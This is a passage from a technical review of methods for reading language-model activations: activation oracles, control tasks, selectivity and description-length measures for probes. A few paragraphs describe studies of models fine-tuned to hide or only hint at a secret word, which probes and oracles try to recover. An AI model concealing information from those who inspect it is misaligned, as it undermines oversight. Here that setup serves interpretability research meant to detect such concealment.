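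With 12,000 training examples for each setting, agreement rose with model size and mostly fell with injection depth. At the earliest layers tested, about a quarter of the way up, agreement was 19.6%, 32.9% and 48.1% for Gemma models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, respectively. At the latest layers, it was 3.9%, 11.2% and 24.5%. Meng and colleagues note that capacity could explain both trends, since larger models can do more and an early injection leaves more layers to work with. They also warn that each setting used a different sparse autoencoder, so the features may have been easier to describe in some settings than in others.

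### Better reading or better guessing

A larger decoder can score higher because it extracts more from the activation, because it does more with what it extracts, or because it may be better at answering the questions without the activation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested the last possibility with a no-activation control that kept the fine-tuned decoder but removed the adapter's output. The control did fairly well on classification but much worse than the full system on facts and summaries, the tasks on which decoder size mattered most.

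This is evidence against the simplest form of guessing, in which the decoder guesses the answer from the question alone. The evidence would be stronger with a no-activation control at every size, but the comparison of sizes covers only decoders that received activations. Larger language models predict text better, so some of the 0.6 bits would probably have disappeared even without an activation.

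Guessing from partial information is harder to rule out. One test text is "Bacqueville is a commune in the Eure department in Normandy in northern France", and the question is which country the place is in. A decoder that recovers only "Normandy", or even just "commune", can answer "France" if it has learned enough geography. Larger models have learned more geography, so their scores on such questions could rise even if they extract exactly the same clues. A no-activation control would not reveal this, because without the activation the decoder has no clues.

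The errors suggest that the decoders do fill gaps in this way. Two language models judged a sample of answers to factual questions and rated 64% to 70% as at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% about the details. In one case, the text reported that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, but the answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep Palestinian refugees out. Lebanon and the security forces probably came from the activation, and the decoder seems to have filled in the rest with details typical of news stories.

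Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the same method to read its own layer-27 activations, had a BERTScore of 0.379, slightly below the 0.388 of the unrelated 14B decoder. Li, Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear advantage in using a copy of the target as the decoder. The results may differ because general knowledge helps a lot in answering questions about encyclopedia entries but only a little in describing directions in the target.

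The results from SAEVerbalizer are easier to interpret because the prompt is the same for every feature and there is no source text to recover, so anything specific in a description has to come from the injected direction. When Meng and colleagues reduced the injection strength $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.01, agreement for their best model fell from 52.3% to 18.9%. The model also needed training to do the task. It agreed with the references 1.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 36.4% of the time after training on 1,500 examples.

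Meng and colleagues also gave the 27B model features from the smaller models, translated by a linear adapter. It scored 18.2% on features from the 1B model, against 17.6% for the 1B model's own verbalizer, and 32.8% on features from the 4B model, against 37.6% for the 4B model's own. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of size came from the larger model's features, or from the match between the features and the model describing them, rather than from a greater ability to turn vectors into descriptions. However, some information may have been lost in the translation.

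### The target's remaining layers as a yardstick

Researchers can easily limit a probe's trained parameters, and can partly control for its pretrained knowledge through their choice of questions. A natural limit on its run-time computation is the number of layers remaining in the target model. In a target with $L$ layers, an activation at layer $\ell$ passes through $L-\ell$ more layers before the model outputs its next token. If extracting a property requires more steps than that, the target cannot have used the property to produce that token. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a single component with their attention-head probe.

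Current probes mostly exceed this limit, some by a wide margin. An activation oracle given an activation from the middle of the target has almost twice as many layers to work with as the target has left. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* takes activations from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, when the target has only four or five of its 32 layers left. Its 4B decoder processes the same information through 36 layers, after the adapter has already transformed it. Biran and colleagues' experiment with two-step questions showed that extra depth can matter a good deal. Karvonen and colleagues chose their injection point by performance. On Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the second layer gave better results than injecting after the first.

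SAEVerbalizer comes closest to the yardstick. It injects each feature at the layer it was taken from and trains only the layers above, so the probe has as many layers left as the target had. Agreement is lower at late layers because the verbalizer has to turn the feature into a description in the few remaining layers, whereas in the target the feature only has to influence the next token. Failure at those layers therefore doesn't show that the target couldn't use the feature. The yardstick is too strict for a probe that answers in sentences unless the experimenter allows extra layers for putting the answer into words, and nobody has established how many to allow.

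The Jacobian lens avoids the problem by giving up sentences. It estimates how a small change in an activation affects the target's final layer, averaged over many prompts and over the current and later token positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ approximates the remaining layers, and the unembedding matrix then ranks the tokens. $J_\ell$ comes from the target's own later computation, so no probe has to learn it from labels. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects this lens mathematically to the best possible linear readout and works out how far the two diverge when the later layers behave nonlinearly. Because $J_\ell$ is an average over prompts, it misses whatever the layers do only for a particular prompt. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the results are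 most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

The limit of $L-\ell$ layers applies to one token at a time. When the target writes a longer text, later positions can attend to the activation again, but the activation's direct influence still passes only through the layers above $\ell$. Any longer chain of reasoning has to go through tokens the target has already written, which an experimenter can read. A generative probe can also extend its reasoning through the tokens it writes, because each one becomes input for the next. A fair comparison of depth would therefore restrict the probe to a one-token answer. Even then, matching the depth does not limit the facts stored in the remaining layers.

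## Control tasks and selectivity

A control task, in which a probe has to learn random labels, is always the counterpart of a real task, with the same inputs and the same possible answers. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang constructed and used it in four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus. Linguists call these word types.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, choosing common tags more often so that the random labels are about as frequent as the real ones.
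3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" is drawn as an adverb, it is an adverb everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, using the same activations, and measure its accuracy on other sentences.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{selectivity} = \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{real}} - \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{control}}.$$

The linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The one-layer MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, and a second hidden layer reduced this to 4.2. The MLP's first hidden layer therefore added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the control. No probe can be expected to reach 100% on the control, because it can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data.

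Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to choose better probes. When they cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its control accuracy fell to 80.6%, while its tagging accuracy remained at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity. In an experiment on grammatical dependencies, the MLP was slightly more accurate on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%), so its selectivity was negative.

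Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers, because training affected it much more than it affected accuracy. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of the network with untrained upper layers, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. They explain that word identity is harder to extract from the trained layer, so a probe that still tags well there must be relying on something else.

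### The objection to structure and randomness

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure (the label depends only on the word type) and randomness (each type's label is drawn independently). Pimentel and colleagues object that these requirements together produce a trivial task that looks little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best solution needs no learned parameters, because it looks up the word in the training data and returns its label, or the most common label if the word is new.

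Choosing a probe for its selectivity means choosing one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorisation should count against a probe when people also learn words by memorising them. They also reinterpret an example from Hewitt and Liang, in which the MLP probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining clues too freely. Pimentel and colleagues see the errors as a reason to use an even better probe, since more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall.

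The objection is convincing if the aim is to estimate how much information an activation contains, but less so if the aim is to learn what ELMo has computed about a sentence, because a lookup table would succeed on any activations that preserve the identity of the words.

Pimentel and colleagues propose keeping the real labels and impoverishing the activation instead. Their control function $\mathbf{c}$ replaces the activation $R$ with a vector that depends only on the word, and the gain is the information about the tag $T$ that this removes:

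$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. With ready-made word vectors as the control, they estimated that BERT's activations added 0.16 bits about English tags, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The estimate was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates reflect how hard it is to train a perfect probe on limited data.

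Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They split a probe's average loss into three parts:

$$\mathrm{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before the probe receives any input, and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A low loss can therefore come from an informative activation or from a probe that has learned the task well, which supports Hewitt and Liang's distinction. Zhu and Rudzicz also show that, if the randomisation is ideal, control tasks and control functions have the same error apart from irrelevant terms.

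That condition matters because their derivation treats the random label as independent of the activation. In Hewitt and Liang's task, each word has a fixed label and the activation reveals the word, so an MLP can learn most of the labels. The experimental support is also weaker than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. This is about as high as the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, but too low to expect the two criteria to select the same probe. Voita and Titov's description length, another alternative, accounts for the probe's complexity instead of comparing the probe with a control.

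### Prompting the target itself

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran an early test of selectivity with a generative model in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave GPT-2 (117 million parameters) a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and took the model's next token as its answer. They added a token to the vocabulary for each tag. Written instructions worked badly, so they used prefix tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights frozen. For tagging, the prefix was 200 vectors long.

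This experiment prompted the target model itself, GPT-2. It used no second model and gave no extracted activations to a probe. The results therefore show how well a trained prefix can get GPT-2 to tag words, but not whether a separate language model can read GPT-2's activations.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan compared prompting against an MLP and a linear classifier, and repeated the tests on a GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. Selectivity is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

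| Method | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity | Tagging, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two controls support opposite conclusions about prompting. It has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most on its own. But on the random GPT-2 it scored only slightly above the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least.

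Li, Cotterell and Sachan trace the disagreement to the assumption that a probe's accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe, because the target cannot encode random labels. Yet all three methods did worse on the control task when GPT-2 had random weights than when it was trained. A method has to recognise the word "dog" to learn its random label, such as "adverb", and the trained model makes this easier. Control accuracy therefore depends on the target's activations as well as the probe's capacity.

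"Probing via Prompting" concludes that prompting learns little on its own and that GPT-2 encodes the linguistic properties tested. It also notes that the prompt is a prefix with trained parameters, which had apparently learned which tag was most common.

The random-weight result is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Randomizing GPT-2's weights leaves an MLP probe intact, but in the prompting experiment GPT-2 also does the classifying, so randomizing its weights destroys the probe along with the target. The 13.14% result shows that a prefix cannot get a random network to tag words, but it is little evidence of how much a prefix can teach a pretrained one. The 74.48% result on random labels suggests that it can teach a great deal. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that noise in the random model may hinder learning, and leave the question to further study.

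### Why a pretrained probe can look selective

With a separate language model as the probe, selectivity runs into a more basic problem:

1. A control task measures how well a probe learns arbitrary labels from training examples.
2. A generative probe used without training on the task has had no such examples, so it scores at chance on random labels.
3. Its selectivity is then its accuracy on the real task minus chance, however it arrived at its real answers.
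4. It may have arrived at them from its own knowledge.

A probe can therefore be highly selective without getting any of its answers from the target.

Suppose an experimenter tests a probe on 100 people, ten from each of ten countries, including Alice Milliat of France. The probe receives the activation at each name and gives the right country for 90 people. For the control task, the experimenter assigns each person one of the ten countries at random. The probe was never given these assignments, so it answers "France" for Milliat whichever country she is assigned, and its answers match the random ones for about 10 of the 100 people. Its selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, about 80 percentage points.

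Now the experimenter removes the activations and writes the names into the questions. A language model that learned about these people in pretraining would again get about 90 right on the real task and 10 on the control. Its selectivity would also be 80 points, although it has no access to the target. A larger model that learned about 97 of the people would have a selectivity of 87 points. Selectivity was meant to correct for capacity, but here it rises with pretrained knowledge.

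The experimenter could instead fine-tune the probe on the random list. Control accuracy would then measure how much the adapter can memorise, which is useful to know when a probe is trained on the task it will be tested on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that activation oracles trained and tested on the same narrow tasks matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. A control task could help show whether those oracles had memorised their training labels.

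Even then, the comparison would be uneven, because a language model can already label "dog" as a noun but would have to learn from scratch to label it as an adverb for the control task. Its accuracy on the control task therefore understates how well it can do the real task without information from the target model.

Advice on probing still typically includes control tasks. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. They are discussing classifiers trained for the task, and the inference does not extend to pretrained probes. For pretrained probes, they warn of a different shortcut, text inversion.

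### Choosing a control for each route

Selectivity cannot distinguish reading from repetition, inference or recall, so an experimenter needs controls that test for those three alternatives. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) follows the useful rule that each control should isolate exactly one rival explanation.

The no-activation control tests whether the probe can answer from the question alone. It is easy to run on the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, because the experimenter only has to leave the placeholder tokens unchanged. If the probe can still answer, it did not need the activation. A failure is harder to interpret, because an oracle that always received activations in training may handle a prompt without them badly.

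Swapping activations between inputs avoids this difficulty. The probe gets the question about Milliat with an activation from a sentence about someone else, so its input is of a familiar kind but has the wrong content. If it still outputs "France", the answer probably comes from the question. If the answer changes to fit the other person, it depends on the activation, but the probe could be repeating a country encoded there, inferring it from a birthplace, or recovering a name and recalling the country that goes with it.

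The experiment that moved activations from one Pythia model to another used swapped activations and random vectors of the right length as controls. Accuracy fell to zero with the random vectors, which ruled out that any vector of that length would work. The experiment swapped activations only between prompts of equal length. Of the 396 prompts, 13 had no partner and kept their own activations, and a stricter version left them out.

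A more demanding swap uses activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, as in AObench, the set of tests released with *Building Better Activation Oracles*. An oracle that recovers only those tokens will give the same answer both times, but one that recovers the earlier text can still pass without reading the target's conclusions. The paper also reports mixed results from rewarding oracles during training for changing their answers after a swap, along with other criteria. An oracle trained this way would need a different test, since it might have learned to vary its answers without making them more accurate.

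A different control is to randomize the target model's weights. Unlike in the prompting experiment, the experimenter can do this and leave the generative probe intact. The experimenter should then retrain the probe on the randomized target's activations, since it might otherwise fail only because they are unfamiliar. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar control to sparse autoencoders and the automatic explanations of their features. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random transformers as for trained ones.

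If a generative probe scored as well on a target with random weights as on the trained one, its score would be no evidence that it had read anything the target learned. A higher score on the trained target would be harder to interpret, because the improvement could come from the probe recovering the input text more accurately. Hewitt and Liang's 96.3% result on an untrained network shows that word identity can survive random weights, but training may still make the text easier to recover.

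A text-only baseline controls for text inversion by giving a language model the whole input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave an ordinary model the target's input along with the question, and it often did as well as the probes. If a probe does better than an equally capable baseline, repetition, inference and recall are poor explanations for the difference, since the baseline could have used them too.

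However, the baseline has to be fair. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalised untrained models that took longer to reach it. The result also depends on how many activations the probe receives. In one test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle had to explain why the target model was about to revise its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, enough to beat a text-only baseline.

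A tie between the oracle and the baseline is also hard to interpret when the baseline is a copy of the target. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that such a copy can compute the same activations when it reads the text. It may then reach the target's conclusion by the same process, so a tie does not show that the oracle failed to read that conclusion from the activations. A tie does suggest that the oracle adds little for someone who already has the text and a copy of the model.

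The remaining option is to change what the target learns. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did this with three versions of their invented biographies. In the first, attributes such as nationality and favourite food matched the associations of each name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third they invented the attributes as well. The probe had to report what the target had learned, without clues in the text or help from general knowledge.

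This is the closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control task, but the random labels are in the target instead of the probe's training data. A high score is therefore evidence that the probe read the attribute from the activation, because recall gives the wrong answer, and so do repetition and inference as long as the input does not reveal the attribute. The experimenter still has to work out what score chance would produce. The Patchscopes test counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of the outputs from injecting the activation at different layers. With few sports or board games to choose from, some matches were probably luck.

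| Control | What counts as passing | What passing rules out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activations | Accuracy falls | Recall from the question alone | The empty prompt may confuse the probe |
| Activations swapped between inputs | The answer follows the activation | Recall from the question alone | The probe may be recovering text |
| Random-weight target | Accuracy is higher on the trained target | Recall from the question alone | Training may make text easier to recover |
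| Text only | The probe beats the baseline | Repetition, inference and recall | The baseline must match the probe in ability and training |
| Knowledge reassigned in the target | The probe gives the reassigned answer | Recall, and also repetition and inference if the text has no clues | Failure does not show that the activation lacks the answer |

Reassigned knowledge can introduce its own shortcut if the probe trains on the altered targets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studied models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and recorded their activations while they wrote uninformative text or answered unrelated requests. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly. But activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to identify each model and match it to its word. A traditional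 control task would be useful here. If the experimenter paired models and words at random and a linear probe learned the pairs just as well, its original score would be weak evidence that it had read the words from the activations. An oracle that had never trained on these models could not use this shortcut.

### Controls for position in a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows how to design a control for linear probes around a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two language models solve problems step by step and recorded an activation at each token the models wrote. They then inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same problem immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't,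 and trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation.

The probes did well, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, and 0.5 is chance. But activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have estimated how far into the chain an activation came from and predicted the usual success rate at that point.

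To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas assigned control labels by position, because random labels for each word type would not have tested it. Their origin control gives every activation at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by working out the position. This control also preserves the overall success rate. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's true success rate but breaks the match between labels and individual activations.

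| Target model | Real task | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Both controls scored above chance, so position provided some information, but it accounted for only a small part of the probes' success. The comparison is convincing because the control probes had the same form and training procedure as the real ones, and no probe was tested on a problem from its own training data. The real probe failed for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where it scored 0.524, slightly worse than its origin control.

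The remaining alternative is that the probe recognises easy problems. Activations at the same position come from different problems, some of which may be easier to recover than others, so such a probe would still beat the within-position control. Shuffling the labels within each chain would test for this, because each problem would keep its own success rate.

The same approach could work for a generative probe, with text in place of position. An experimenter could fine-tune ten copies of a target, each on a different nationality for the same invented person, then run the same sentence through all of them. The probe would get the same question for each copy and would not have trained on any of them. A probe relying on repetition, inference or recall would give the same answer for every copy and be right about one time in ten, so a probe that did reliably better must be using what the copies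 had learned.

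## Description length when the answer is a sentence

Two probes can tag words equally accurately even if one has learned a simple rule and the other has memorised a long list. Voita and Titov's description-length measure can distinguish them because it counts the bits needed to send the probe as well as the labels, and the rule takes fewer bits to send than the list.

### Two codes for a classifier

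The variational code transmits the probe's weights explicitly. Sending every weight at full precision would waste bits, because many weights can vary without changing the predictions. The sender therefore describes the weights $\theta$ by a probability distribution $\beta$, and both parties agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, which states what weights they expect before training. The total length is

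$$L^{\mathrm{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \parallel \alpha).$$

The first term is the code length of the labels $y_i$ given the activations $h_i$, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$. The KL term measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can stay close to the prior, so it adds almost nothing to the description length.

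The online code never transmits the weights. Sender and receiver agree on an untrained probe, a random seed and a training procedure, and they divide the $n$ labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1, \dots, t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block with a uniform code, at $\log_2 K$ bits for each of $K$ possible labels. Both parties then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to code the next block:

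$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}}\mid h_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}}).$$

Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data, and so on up to 50% and 100%. If a probe learns a pattern from the first few blocks, nearly all the later labels take few bits to encode. Arbitrary labels continue to take many bits for longer, because the probe cannot predict a word's label until the word has appeared.

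The experiment applied a two-layer MLP probe to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and control task. Layer 0 holds the vectors for single words, without context. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
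| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits. The variational code also prunes unneeded units from the probe. The layer 1 probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and kept 55 and 35 units for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control.

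Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. At layer 1, the online code for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. The code for the random tags ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits and was longest for the smallest probes, which have the least room to memorise, so the size of the gap between the two tasks depended on the probe.

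Description length also separated trained from random targets better than accuracy did. On a larger tagging dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, was an exception. At layer 2, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3).

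### Dependence on the number of examples

A code length is specific to the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that changing the size can reverse a comparison between representations. With 461 tagged words, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code, about 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, its code was about 76% longer than layer 1's. Layer 0's single-word vectors are easier to learn from when there is little data, but they lack the context needed to do well when there is more.

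Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length, which fixes a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead of a number of examples:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max(0,\; L(n)-\varepsilon).$$

$L(n)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $n$ examples. The sum stops growing once the probe reaches the target loss, so more data no longer changes the result. If the data run out first, the result is only a lower bound. With 461 words, none of ELMo's layers reached a target loss of 0.1, so that was too little data to rank them. With the full dataset, layer 1 reached the target after 237,967 words, layer 2 needed all 474,838, and layer 0 never reached it.

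This dependence matters more for a generative probe, which may be able to produce most of the answers before it receives any examples. With a small dataset, a probe could achieve the shortest code simply because it has the most pretrained knowledge.

### From labels to sentences

No published study appears to have measured a description length for a generative probe. The extension from labels to sentences is therefore a derivation, though a short one. Suppose the answer to question $q_i$ consists of the tokens $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$, including the token that marks its end. The receiver has the activations $h_i$ and the question. A probe trained on the first $j$ blocks then codes the answer in

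$$\ell_j(i) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_{i,t}\mid h_i, q_i, y_{i,<t})$$

bits, and the online code for the dataset adds these costs up:

$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = \sum_{j=0}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i\in B_{j+1}}\ell_j(i).$$

$B_{j+1}$ is the next block. The pretrained probe $\theta_0$ codes the first block, because a uniform code over a language model's vocabulary would use up to 17 bits per token.

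Researchers already compute most of this in training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trains an inverter, a probe that reconstructs the target's input text, by minimising the same sum divided by the number of tokens. Its results also show a weakness of the sum, which counts a bit used to encode "the" as much as a bit used to encode a date. A separate model that answered questions using only the reconstructed texts scored 0.458 when the inverter had trained on this loss alone, and 0.608 after four more rounds of training that rewarded the right gist, details and names. A short code for the whole text is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the probe has recovered the parts a researcher cares about.

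Later tokens can also take few bits to encode for reasons unrelated to the activation, since a language model can often complete a phrase from its first token. In "She is from France", the activation may help predict only one token, and averaging over all the tokens would hide that.

### Charging for pretrained weights

An eight-billion-parameter probe stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 128 billion bits. Voita and Titov's 950,028 training tags take about 5.2 million bits with a uniform code and no probe. If the message has to include the pretrained weights, a probe this large can't produce a shorter message than the uniform code on a dataset of this size, whatever the activations contain.

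The alternative is to assume that the sender and receiver already have the pretrained weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) does this for fine-tuning in general, and counts only the bits needed to send the labels. We can build the same assumption into the variational code by centring its prior on the pretrained weights, so that a weight adds bits only if training changes it.

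Sharing the weights is reasonable, but it also means that the description length leaves out any knowledge stored in them. Suppose a question contains the name Alice Milliat, and the probe gives "France" a probability of 0.9 without any activation. Encoding the answer then takes only 0.15 bits. Comparing this code length with the one for a random label does not help, for the same reason that selectivity fails for pretrained probes.

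### One answer in many wordings

"France", "She is French" and "Her country is France" express the same answer, but the description length is calculated for one exact string. If a probe gives the correct answer a total probability of 0.8, split equally among four wordings, each wording has a probability of 0.2 and takes 2.3 bits to encode, while the answer alone would take only 0.3 bits. The other two bits identify the wording, and an activation with more information about the answer would not remove them. Fine-tuning can reduce these extra bits by teaching the probe the style of the reference answers, but then the early part of the online code partly measures how fast the probe learns that style. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer.

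Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) report the closest published measurements in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They tested four oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever writing it. When the oracles answered in free text, at least 98% of each oracle's wrong answers named none of the 20 words. These answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", or were blank. Torrielli and colleagues then computed the probability of each secret word as the answer, multiplying over its tokens, and rescaled the 20 results to sum to one. This method found the right word in 32% to 48% of the same samples. In free text, the generic words had been taking probability from an answer that the oracle could partly identify.

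Scoring a fixed list of answers removes most of the competition between wordings. When there is no list, an experimenter can sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share of the samples as its probability. This fails for rare answers, because a correct answer that never appears in 20 samples gets an estimated probability of zero and an infinite code length.

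The wording of the question also affects the oracle's accuracy. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave an oracle activations from text in which the target model had already committed to recommending walking, and changed only the question. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and 11 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive. The last question names both options, so guessing between them at random would average 8 correct answers. Naming the options shortens the code even if the probe gets no information from the activations.

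### Charging for an adapter

Fine-tuning adds weights that the receiver does not have. A rank-64 LoRA adapter for a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 524,288 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take 8.4 million bits, more than all of Voita and Titov's tags take under the uniform code.

However, the parameter count is a poor measure of what the adapter has learned. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that thousands to tens of thousands could close 95% of it.

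The online code avoids counting parameters, because the receiver can train the same adapter on the labels already sent. The cost of the adapter is then the extra bits spent on early labels, while the probe was still learning. Donoway and colleagues define this as excess description length:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the model's loss on each label just before it trains on that label, and $L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a related quantity, regret, which subtracts the finished model's loss on the training labels instead of its loss on new examples.

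Regret includes everything the adapter stored, while excess description length includes only what helps with new examples, so the two differ when an adapter memorises. Suppose an adapter trains on 1,000 labels, each drawn independently from 16 possibilities, which take about 4,000 bits to send. If the finished adapter has memorised them all, it can encode them again in almost no bits, so the regret is about 4,000 bits. New labels still take four bits each, so the excess description length is about zero. It would be positive for Hewitt and Liang's random labels, because the same word keeps the same label in new sentences.

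Neither number shows whether the probe relied on the activation. *Bits That Count* measured excess description length in several families of language models and found that bringing out an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one. Sometimes a few bits from one example were enough. When a classifier with random initial weights learns fast, this suggests that the activations represent the property clearly. A pretrained probe may learn just as fast because its pretraining already covered the subject and it only had to learn which question to answer.

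Activation oracles further complicate measuring description length, because they come with an adapter already trained on about a million examples. If the online code starts from the finished oracle, the description length excludes that training. This seems acceptable as long as the comparison is with a probe that had equivalent training without activations.

### The saving from the activation

The cost of the pretrained weights cancels when the same probe codes the same answers twice, once with the target's activation $h$ and once without it. The informative quantity is the difference:

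$$\Delta = L(y\mid q) - L(y\mid q,h).$$

The idea has precedents. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) counts an additional input as helpful exactly when it shortens the description of the labels. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measures how many bits a frozen language model saves on a text when it receives one added vector, and *Progressive Cramming* (2026) applies the measure to four model families. In both studies, the researchers optimised the vector to make the model reproduce the text, so the results show how much a vector can carry but don't establish how much a target's own activations convey.

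An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why the baseline matters. A probe has to name a person's country from a list of 16:

| Code | Bits per answer |
|---|---|
| Uniform over 16 countries | 4.0 |
| Probe with the name, no activation | 1.0 |
| Probe with the name and the activation | 0.9 |

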